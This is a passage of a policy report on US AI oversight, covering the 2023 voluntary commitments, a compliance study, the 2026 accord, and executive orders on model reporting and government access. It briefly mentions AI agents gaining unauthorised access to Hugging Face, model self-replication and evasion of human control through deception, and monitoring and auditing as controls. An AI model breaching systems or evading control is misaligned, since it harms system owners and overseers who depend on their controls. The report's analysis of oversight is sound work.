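The July text covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a new one had to surpass. It therefore excluded every model in use that summer, and a company that trailed the leaders could keep releasing new models that the text did not cover.

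Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 on some general measure of ability, and a smaller company whose best model scores 60 then releases models that score 70, 80 and 90. The July wording does not commit the company to red-teaming any of them, even though the last may be about as dangerous as the best model on the market.

In September the White House changed the comparison, so that the commitments covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced one. All three of the smaller company's releases would count, because each is more powerful than the company's previous best. The change was a necessary improvement, since several of the new signatories were far behind the frontier.

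The September wording still excluded models already on sale. If the same company followed its 90-point model with a cheaper one that scored 75, the cheaper model would be out of scope, however many people used it. The word "overall" left another gap, because a model could become much better at biology without becoming more powerful overall. The red-teaming promise applied to major public releases, so it did not cover models that a company used only internally. Anderljung and colleagues had given internal use as one reason to license development as well as release.

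### Checking the promises

Wang and colleagues, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, made the first comprehensive check of whether companies kept the commitments. They divided the text into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, or indicator, which gave 480 scores across 16 companies. They based each score on material the company had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and bug bounty pages. They did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence about itself.

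Two of the four researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%, and all four discussed the rest. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, so the scoring involved a good deal of judgment. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the ambiguous wording of the commitments.

The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring worked. It has three indicators:

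- Does the company store and handle the weights in a suitably secure environment?
- Does it have a robust programme for detecting insider threats?
- Does it limit access to staff whose jobs require it?

Amazon earned the first of three points, a score of 33%, because it had described how its cloud division secures model weights. The researchers found no information about insider threats specific to its flagship model, Nova, or evidence that only staff who needed the weights could access them. OpenAI and Microsoft scored two each because both described a secure research environment and access controls. Anthropic also scored two, and was the only company to mention an insider-risk programme. Salesforce offers insider-threat detection as a service, but got no point because the researchers saw no clear sign that it applied the service to its own AI systems.

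Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. The body of the study gives an average of 22.9%, apparently because of Palantir. The researchers did not consider Palantir a frontier developer, so they gave it all three points by default in their detailed scores, but they still listed it among the eleven zeros. Those points raise the total from 8 out of 48 (17%) to 11 out of 48 (22.9%).

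Across all eight commitments OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, with four.

| Signed | Overall score | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
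| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

These figures come from the study's table of individual scores. The study's text gives 36.7% for both Palantir and Scale AI, but the group average matches only the higher scores in the table. The overall average is 53% in the abstract of Wang and colleagues' preprint, 54% in the abstract of their conference paper and 52% on their page on the conference website. The results sections of the preprint and the conference paper both give 53.3%, or 256 of the 480 points.

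Even the overall average of 53.3% is a little high, because the researchers gave all four watermarking points by default to each of the eight companies that made no audio or image models. This helped make watermarking the best-scoring commitment, at 92.2%. Excluding those 32 points lowers the overall average to 50%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. All 16 got a point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the institute examine their models directly. They were also the only two to show that they had red-teamed for every risk on the White House's list. No company met the researchers' standard for helping citizens to understand the technology.

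Companies scored an average of 34.4% on third-party reporting, and eight scored zero. Secrecy is a poor explanation for these low scores, because a bounty attracts few reports unless outsiders know about it.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores reflect which companies signed more than any effect of signing.

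### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence from the company. It does not prove that the company broke its promise. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never agreed to publish proof of what they had done. A company might guard its weights well and say nothing about it, because a detailed description could help a thief. It might also have given the government information that it was not free to publish. The 17% for weight security therefore measures disclosure and does not show that eleven companies left their models unprotected.

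The researchers gave points for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour conflicted with them, so a point does not prove good conduct. Meta, for example, received one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Evidence from outside the companies' own documents suggests that some of the gaps were real. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported the findings of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work. OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. The bug bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to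 test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this test. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

Stein-Perlman thought that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments. The language was so loose that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied. This is a worse problem than a few broken promises, because a company can meet loosely worded commitments without doing what readers assume it promised.

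### Speed without a monitor

Pledges have advantages. The White House got its first seven signatures within eight months of ChatGPT's release, while Congress was still holding hearings. Companies can try different methods and change them as the technology changes, and the same promises can apply in several countries without anyone reconciling those countries' laws. Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step because they let policymakers see how early versions of possible rules work in practice.

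The argument from prototypes is the most interesting of these, but it depends on someone recording how the trial goes, and the White House gave nobody that job. No official collected progress reports or checked the companies' claims, and companies faced no penalty for failing to meet their commitments. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

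Outsiders had to collect information on what the companies had done. For the first anniversary, a journalist at MIT Technology Review wrote to the seven original signatories and heard back from six. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done and invited them to answer commitment by commitment. Google did, and under information sharing it listed a public research programme, another set of voluntary commitments, industry guidance, a safety benchmark and a public competition to find harmful images. None of these entries describes a private warning to a government about a dangerous capability. Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025), sent twelve days after the deadline, began with eight "dimensions" of responsible AI, which were Amazon's own and did not correspond to the eight commitments.

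Companies also judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed to have shared information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a web page that lists each of its commitments next to the actions it has taken. Critics can check those actions, although the page doesn't prove compliance.

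Wang and colleagues recommend that governments word commitments precisely, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring the commitments to each company or its role in the supply chain, because it makes little sense to ask a firm that mostly doesn't build models to protect model weights better. Finally, they recommend making public verification possible, for instance by having each company publish a report after six months on what it has done and what it changed because of the pledge.

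The recommendation on verification matters most, because a precise promise that nobody can check is little more useful than a vague one. Vague wording also becomes clearer once companies have to explain publicly how they interpreted it and critics can dispute that interpretation. The White House could have secured six-monthly reports simply by asking for them while the companies were keen to sign.

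### The accord of September 2026

The Trump administration returned to voluntary commitments three years later. Its June 2026 order on voluntary model-sharing let the government examine frontier models before public release, under a confidential framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

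On 29 September Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The same day, he told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, so the title does not imply machines beyond human ability. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the voluntary commitments in July 2023, did not sign the accord.

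The accord followed a series of security breaches by AI agents. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the best known, in which many agents gained unauthorised access in July to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks and makes sure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the words quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).
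2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves.

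The external auditor is the main advance on the 2023 commitments. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* compares this to the audits that banks and public companies already undergo, and argues that it suits a field where detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete. The accord also covers training, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model in-house. Its promises are easier to check than "advancing privacy", because whether a company has hired an auditor is a yes-or-no question.

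It is much less clear what the auditor will test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. If a company's only control against hacking is one test shortly before release, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the test properly even if the model had broken into an outside system during training. Unless the signatories agree on demanding standards, such an audit mostly shows that a company follows its own rules.

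The accord does little about the other two recommendations. The same page applies to OpenAI and to Nvidia, which is chiefly a chipmaker. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn less than it did under the 2023 commitment on reporting. The layers also leave out bug bounties, watermarks and the protection of model weights.

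The accord does not fill the gap in oversight either. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review notes that it sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing released by then gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reported that the group would write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman also sits on the force, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies. The commission's power to compel testimony and documents comes from existing law, not the accord.

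CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that members of the administration's task force met the signatories on 3 December to follow up, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. The companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. The 2023 signatories had no such deadlines. But the White House announced no date for publishing the standards or the auditors' findings.

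## The US executive order of October 2023

Under the voluntary commitments, each company decided what to tell the government about its models. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made some of that disclosure compulsory. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can't impose a duty on a private company unless Congress has passed a law that allows it, so the White House relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure military supplies during the Korean War.

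The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Most of it sets tasks and deadlines for agencies on subjects from consumer protection to federal hiring. Section 4.2, which is about two pages long, contains the duties for AI developers and cloud companies.

### Which models the order covered

In the official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a dual-use foundation model is one that meets five conditions:

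- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word of a text.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the learned numbers that include its weights.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

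The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

Nobody can check the last condition before a model exists, and Biden wanted reports from companies that were still planning one. He therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the secretary did so, the following thresholds applied:

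| What a company had | Threshold for reporting |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations of training compute |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins | More than 10²³ operations of training compute |
| A computing cluster in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training |

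The thresholds counted integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer couldn't avoid them by switching to a different kind of arithmetic.

The biological threshold fits poorly with the definition. A model trained only on protein sequences has not learned from broad data, has few uses outside biology, and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters. The interim threshold still covered such a model because it applied to "any model" above the stated compute. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left such narrow systems out of their proposal. Biden's order included one kind, at a thousandth of the general threshold, and gave no reason for that number.

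### What developers had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring ongoing reports from companies developing potential dual-use foundation models. Companies had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the models' weights, and what physical and digital security protected those weights.

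Finally, a company had to report its red-teaming results and what it had done in response. Biden told NIST to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report any tests it had run on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had not tested for self-replication, for example, had no results to report. The four subjects closely match the topics in the voluntary commitments.

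Owners of large computing clusters had to report the existence, location and computing power of each cluster, whether or not they developed models themselves.

The reports on weight security would have filled a gap, since most signatories of the voluntary commitments had published little about weight security. A confidential report to the government is also less likely to help a thief than a public one.

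Section 4.2 did not let Commerce act on what it learned, however. If a company reported that its new model could help an amateur design a pathogen, officials could not use the section to delay the release or demand better safeguards. They would have had to persuade the company or find another law. In the terms of the Senate debate, Biden had created something close to registration but had not introduced licensing.

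### What the thresholds meant in practice

The two main numbers are easier to understand together. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 40% utilisation the same training run takes 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days, and at 30% it takes about 39 days.

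The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so the same cluster at 40% utilisation would pass it in about 42 minutes. A laboratory with a thousandth of the computing power would need 29 days.

A company could easily cross the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster. The company in the earlier licensing example used 25,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Suppose each chip has a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, at the precision then common for training. The cluster's maximum is then 2.5 × 10¹⁹, a quarter of the reporting threshold. The company would have to report its model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations over 231 days to train, but not the cluster that trained it. A cluster would need about 100,000 such chips to be reportable.

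Officials would have learned from the cluster reports who could train a very large model quickly, and from the model reports who was doing so. In 2023 both kinds of report were mostly about the future. Even in September 2024, the Commerce Department thought all or virtually all models in use fell below the model threshold.

A number like 10²⁶ let a company work out for itself whether it was covered, unlike the wording of the voluntary commitments. But it would need regular revision, as a licensing threshold would. One critic, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to compute thresholds when Commerce consulted on its permanent rules (Omaar, 2024, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

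### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Developers can rent computing clusters instead of buying them, so Biden directed Commerce to propose a rule for cloud companies, which the order calls providers of "Infrastructure as a Service". If a foreign customer used a US provider's computers to train a large model that might be useful for malicious hacking, the provider would have to report the training run to Commerce and name the customer.

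Many foreign customers buy computing power through a reseller in their own country. Under the proposed duty, the reseller would report its customers' large training runs to the US provider, which would pass the reports to Commerce. The provider would have to cut off resellers that refused to report. Like banks, resellers would also have to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records such as their names, payment details and internet addresses. Commerce could exempt a reseller with good security practices.

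This part of the order had a separate legal basis from the part covering domestic developers. It rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Successive presidents had maintained such an emergency over foreign cyberattacks since 2015.

The interim test for cloud companies had a loophole that the test for developers did not. A foreign customer's run was reportable only if it both used more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster above the 10²⁰ threshold. A customer could rent a cluster half that size, run it at 40% utilisation and reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days without triggering a report. Commerce could have fixed this in its final rule, but it had not finalised its January 2024 proposal when Biden left office.

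### Export controls on chips

The cloud duty mattered partly because the United States was already restricting who could buy advanced AI chips. In October 2022 Commerce began requiring a licence to export the most advanced ones to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips above a set rate. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections between chips.

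In October 2023, about two weeks before Biden signed the executive order, Commerce closed that gap. It stopped considering connection speed and instead judged chips by total processing performance and performance relative to size, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, to make it harder for Chinese buyers to get chips through those countries. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in American data centres.

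Commerce has changed the rules several times since. In January 2025 Biden's officials issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which Trump's officials withdrew in May before companies had to comply. In January 2026 the department began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The H200 is more powerful than the chips the 2023 rules allowed. The controls on China have loosened, but the basic licence requirement outlasted the executive order. It rests on a 2018 statute that Congress wrote for export controls, so its legal basis was never in much doubt.

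### The first reports and the proposed rule

Commerce met the 90-day deadline for developers' reports with two days to spare. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs the export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence, so outsiders can't tell how useful the answers were.

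In September 2024 the bureau published a notice in the Federal Register (2024) proposing to replace the one-off survey with a quarterly reporting requirement. Each quarter, companies would report any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. For example, a company that planned a large training run for September would have to notify the bureau by 15 April. The bureau would then send detailed questions about training, weights and red-teaming, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven days to clarify one. A company could stop filing after seven consecutive quarters with nothing to report.

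The notice also counted a multiplication followed by an addition, the basic step in training a neural network, as two operations. Without this rule, a company could have counted a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations as 6 × 10²⁵ and not reported it. For clusters, the bureau raised the minimum connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It planned a separate survey for biological models.

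Biden's interim threshold applied to a *model* trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the bureau's applied to a *training run* of that size. This change could have mattered more than the bureau seems to have intended. One developer could have published a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations and another could have trained it further, without either having a run to report. The bureau counted fine-tuning as training, but that would not have closed the gap if each developer's run was below the threshold.

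The Bureau of Industry and Security described the reports as vital for ensuring that the technology met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposed rule set no such standards. It required companies to answer questions, and officials would still have needed the expertise to judge the answers. The bureau also called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it.

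The burden on industry was small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of work for one employee.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Federal Register notice of September 2024 also sets out the government's legal argument. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from any person to administer the act, explicitly including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Congress defined national defence to include homeland security and directly related activities. The bureau had already used this power to survey other industries about their employment, supply chains and finances.

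The bureau then had to connect AI models to defence. It pointed out that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and argued that they would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. Officials therefore needed to know who was developing such models to decide whether to encourage more. They needed safety results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details because an enemy might sabotage or steal a model. They also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so that the defence industry could prepare for adversaries who used them.

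Ashley Mehra, a law student at Yale and a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued against this in *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025). She accepted that the act's language on information is broad, but argued that the president may demand information only to serve the act's purpose of ensuring that the country has the goods and services its defence requires. Past presidents mostly used the act for tangible needs such as minerals, fuel, ventilators and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, she wrote, and Biden's concerns about discrimination, labelling and ethical development had no clear connection to defence. She thought the reports were really meant to prepare for future regulation, which Congress had not authorised.

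She also thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorization from Congress before accepting that the executive has a power of great economic or political importance.

Parts of this are persuasive, but Mehra takes her examples of vague purposes from the order's opening sections, which state its general aims. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and the tests it lists concern biological weapons and hacking, which are much closer to defence than discrimination is. Her history of the act is mostly about powers to direct or expand production. The power to collect information for industry studies is separate, and it is milder than the power to tell a company what to build. The estimated 5,000 hours of paperwork a year also weakens the major questions argument, because it is hard to see that as a matter of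 vast economic significance.

Her better point is about the purpose of the reporting. An industry study normally ends with a report on the industry's condition, but the proposed rule would have created a permanent duty to report every quarter. Officials included some of the questions, such as whether a model could copy itself, because they worried about the models, not because the armed forces needed to buy them. The bureau's argument that the answers would guide investment in the defence industry is possible but strained. A narrower survey about production, security and suitability for military use would have been much easier to defend.

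Mehra thought a president could lawfully use the act to require AI developers to disclose security vulnerabilities, or to test whether their models could counter cyberattacks, if the order identified specific foreign threats and a real defence need. Under that test, much of section 4.2 would survive. The dispute is therefore mainly about how closely each question the government asks AI companies must relate to defence. No court settled it while the order was in force.

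### The rescission

Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he used Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a number of Biden's orders. The reporting scheme had lasted less than 15 months. Public comments on the proposed rule had closed in October 2024, but the bureau had not finalised the rule.

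The rescission ended the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. In 2024, the bureau had cited the act, a delegation in a 2012 executive order and Biden's order as its authority. Trump's Commerce Department could therefore have sent AI developers another survey on the same legal theory. Repeal was easy because the duty Biden's order created lasted only as long as the president wanted it, and Congress had never voted on it.

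### The order of June 2026

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. An early draft of a new order would have made government review before release compulsory. A later draft provided for 90 days' access. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, made access voluntary and limited it to 30 days.

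The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and to decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive systems, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, that will get the model early.

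The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public release, so the government can see a model earlier than the phrase "pre-release access" suggests.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Test for coverage | Published compute thresholds | Classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
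| What the government receives | Written reports on plans, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Who decides which models are covered | Commerce Department | Director of the NSA |
| Statute cited for developers' duties | Defense Production Act | None |

Access to a model is more useful to a competent tester than a report about it, because the tester can try attacks the developer never thought of. In this respect Trump's voluntary scheme is stronger than Biden's compulsory one. But companies can decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear what resources agencies will have to build the tests.

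Trump's scheme is also narrower. Its benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. Biden's order covered both dangers and set a special threshold for biology. The Congressional Research Service describes this change as part of a shift from AI safety (how models behave) to AI security (protection against attacks).

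### A definition nobody outside can read

Officials had until 1 August 2026 to decide what counts as a covered frontier model. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House had invited industry partners to a meeting to discuss the framework.

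No public definition followed. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that only the large companies had read the framework and that the White House had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced systems. That description is the think tank's own, and it omits the cyber threshold that the order requires.

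There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the agency most. But the government can keep a test secret and still publish the rules for who has to take it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The rules gave the key lengths at which encryption software needed review and the performance levels at which hardware needed it, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. She suggests a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, which would work much like the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order.

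The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem. The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The federation, a science policy group, proposes giving the assessment to government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and their staff could work with classified material. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This seems a good compromise, although the extra review would use up some of the 30 days.

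### How voluntary the 2026 scheme is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress says this removed them from public access, and De Mooy says the shutdown lasted 19 days. Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

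The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now in effect runs a licensing system. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, because both episodes took place before officials had finished the framework and so don't show how it operates. The think tank is also a firm opponent of the administration, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model knows that the government made a competitor withdraw two, which is likely to affect its decision.

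The law gives companies some protection. Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the administration could not have made the framework compulsory, because the order cites no statute that would allow it, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But a statute does authorize export controls, and Commerce has shown that it will use them on models as well as chips. A company that refuses to share its next model would not violate the June order, but it can't be sure that Commerce would leave the model on the market.

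## NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and the shortage of government expertise

Biden assigned the guidance on red-teaming to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress founded in 1901 to provide reliable scientific measurements. NIST publishes mostly voluntary standards. It does not regulate AI developers, and in 2023 it had little money for AI.

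### The framework of January 2023

NIST's best-known work on AI before the order was its AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress had requested in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The framework is voluntary for organisations that build or use AI, and has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage.

Suppose a bank wants a model to screen loan applications. Under "govern", it decides who is responsible for the model and who can switch it off. Under "map", it writes down what the model is for and who it could hurt, such as applicants it wrongly rejects. Under "measure", it tests how often the model makes that mistake and whether the rate differs between groups. Under "manage", it decides which problems to fix first and whether to use the model at all.

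NIST's framework does not specify what error rate is too high, so two banks could follow it faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same model. This flexibility lets a hospital and an airline use the same document, but an official who wanted to reject a dangerous model could not point to a standard in it that the model had failed.

### The deadline of July 2024

Most of NIST's tasks under the order fell due on 26 July 2024, 270 days after Biden signed it. By then the agency had to:

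- write a companion to the framework for generative AI;
- adapt its advice on secure software to generative AI and dual-use foundation models;
- write guidelines for red-teaming, especially of dual-use foundation models;
- start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with a focus on cyberattacks and biology.

In January 2024 Axios reported that the order placed 150 requirements on federal agencies, by a Stanford count. The Commerce Department had the second most, after the Executive Office of the President, and industry sources said NIST had the heaviest workload of any agency.

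NIST met the July deadline for much of this work. It published final guidance on generative AI and on secure software, but only a draft of its guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models. It issued a second draft in January 2025 and had not finalised the guidelines when Biden left office. NIST was much less equipped to test models itself than to write documents quickly.

### Ten million dollars and a consortium

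Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* put NIST's staff at about 3,400 and its annual budget at just over $1.6 billion. NIST's 2024 budget request included $5 million for AI research, or about 0.3% of its annual budget. NIST had drawn up the request months before the order, so it did not account for the new tasks. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said the money would expand the agency's capacity to build trust in AI systems. NIST's press office declined to answer Government Executive's questions.

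In February 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NIST could plan better for its future workforce and should keep better track of whether its special hiring and pay powers were working. NIST's buildings were also in poor condition, with a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million.

In January 2024 a group of senators asked for $10 million to set up an AI safety institute at NIST. Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for NIST's budget, told Axios that the amount was "a reasonable start". Carl Holshouser of TechNet, a technology trade association, called it inadequate. If each expert costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 of them for a year, with nothing left for computers.

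Members of Congress worried that NIST, which was short of money, would rely on experts from AI companies that had a stake in the standards. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties also wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research. They complained that AI safety research often lacked scrutiny from outside the field, and asked how NIST would choose whom to fund.

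NIST nevertheless relied on outsiders for much of its AI work. In 2024 it launched a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organisations to advise on measuring AI safety, and charged $1,000 to join. Membership later reached about 280. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so the public can't tell how far its members shaped NIST's standards.

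### What happened to earlier AI mandates

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examined how federal agencies had handled instructions about AI in two of President Trump's executive orders and one act of Congress. The AI Leadership Order of 2019 promoted research, training and public trust in AI. The Trustworthy AI Order of December 2020 set principles for the government's own use of AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 was meant to give agencies guidance and expertise.

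The three Stanford researchers went through each text and listed every instruction to a federal body, such as "shall publish" or "shall review", for a total of 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched the public record for evidence that agencies had carried them out, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where an instruction was ambiguous. The counts below are the ones that match the percentages they reported.

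| Legal instrument | Requirements | Implemented | Not implemented | Could not be confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 1 | 13 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 7 | 26 |

The study's abstract gives the implemented share as under 40%, but the detailed result is about 27%. The text says that agencies implemented 11 requirements, but 27% of 45 is 12, and only 12 makes the columns add up. The summary table also seems to have its "implemented" and "not implemented" headings swapped. The text says that agencies missed all four of the act's requirements with deadlines, which matches the counts here.

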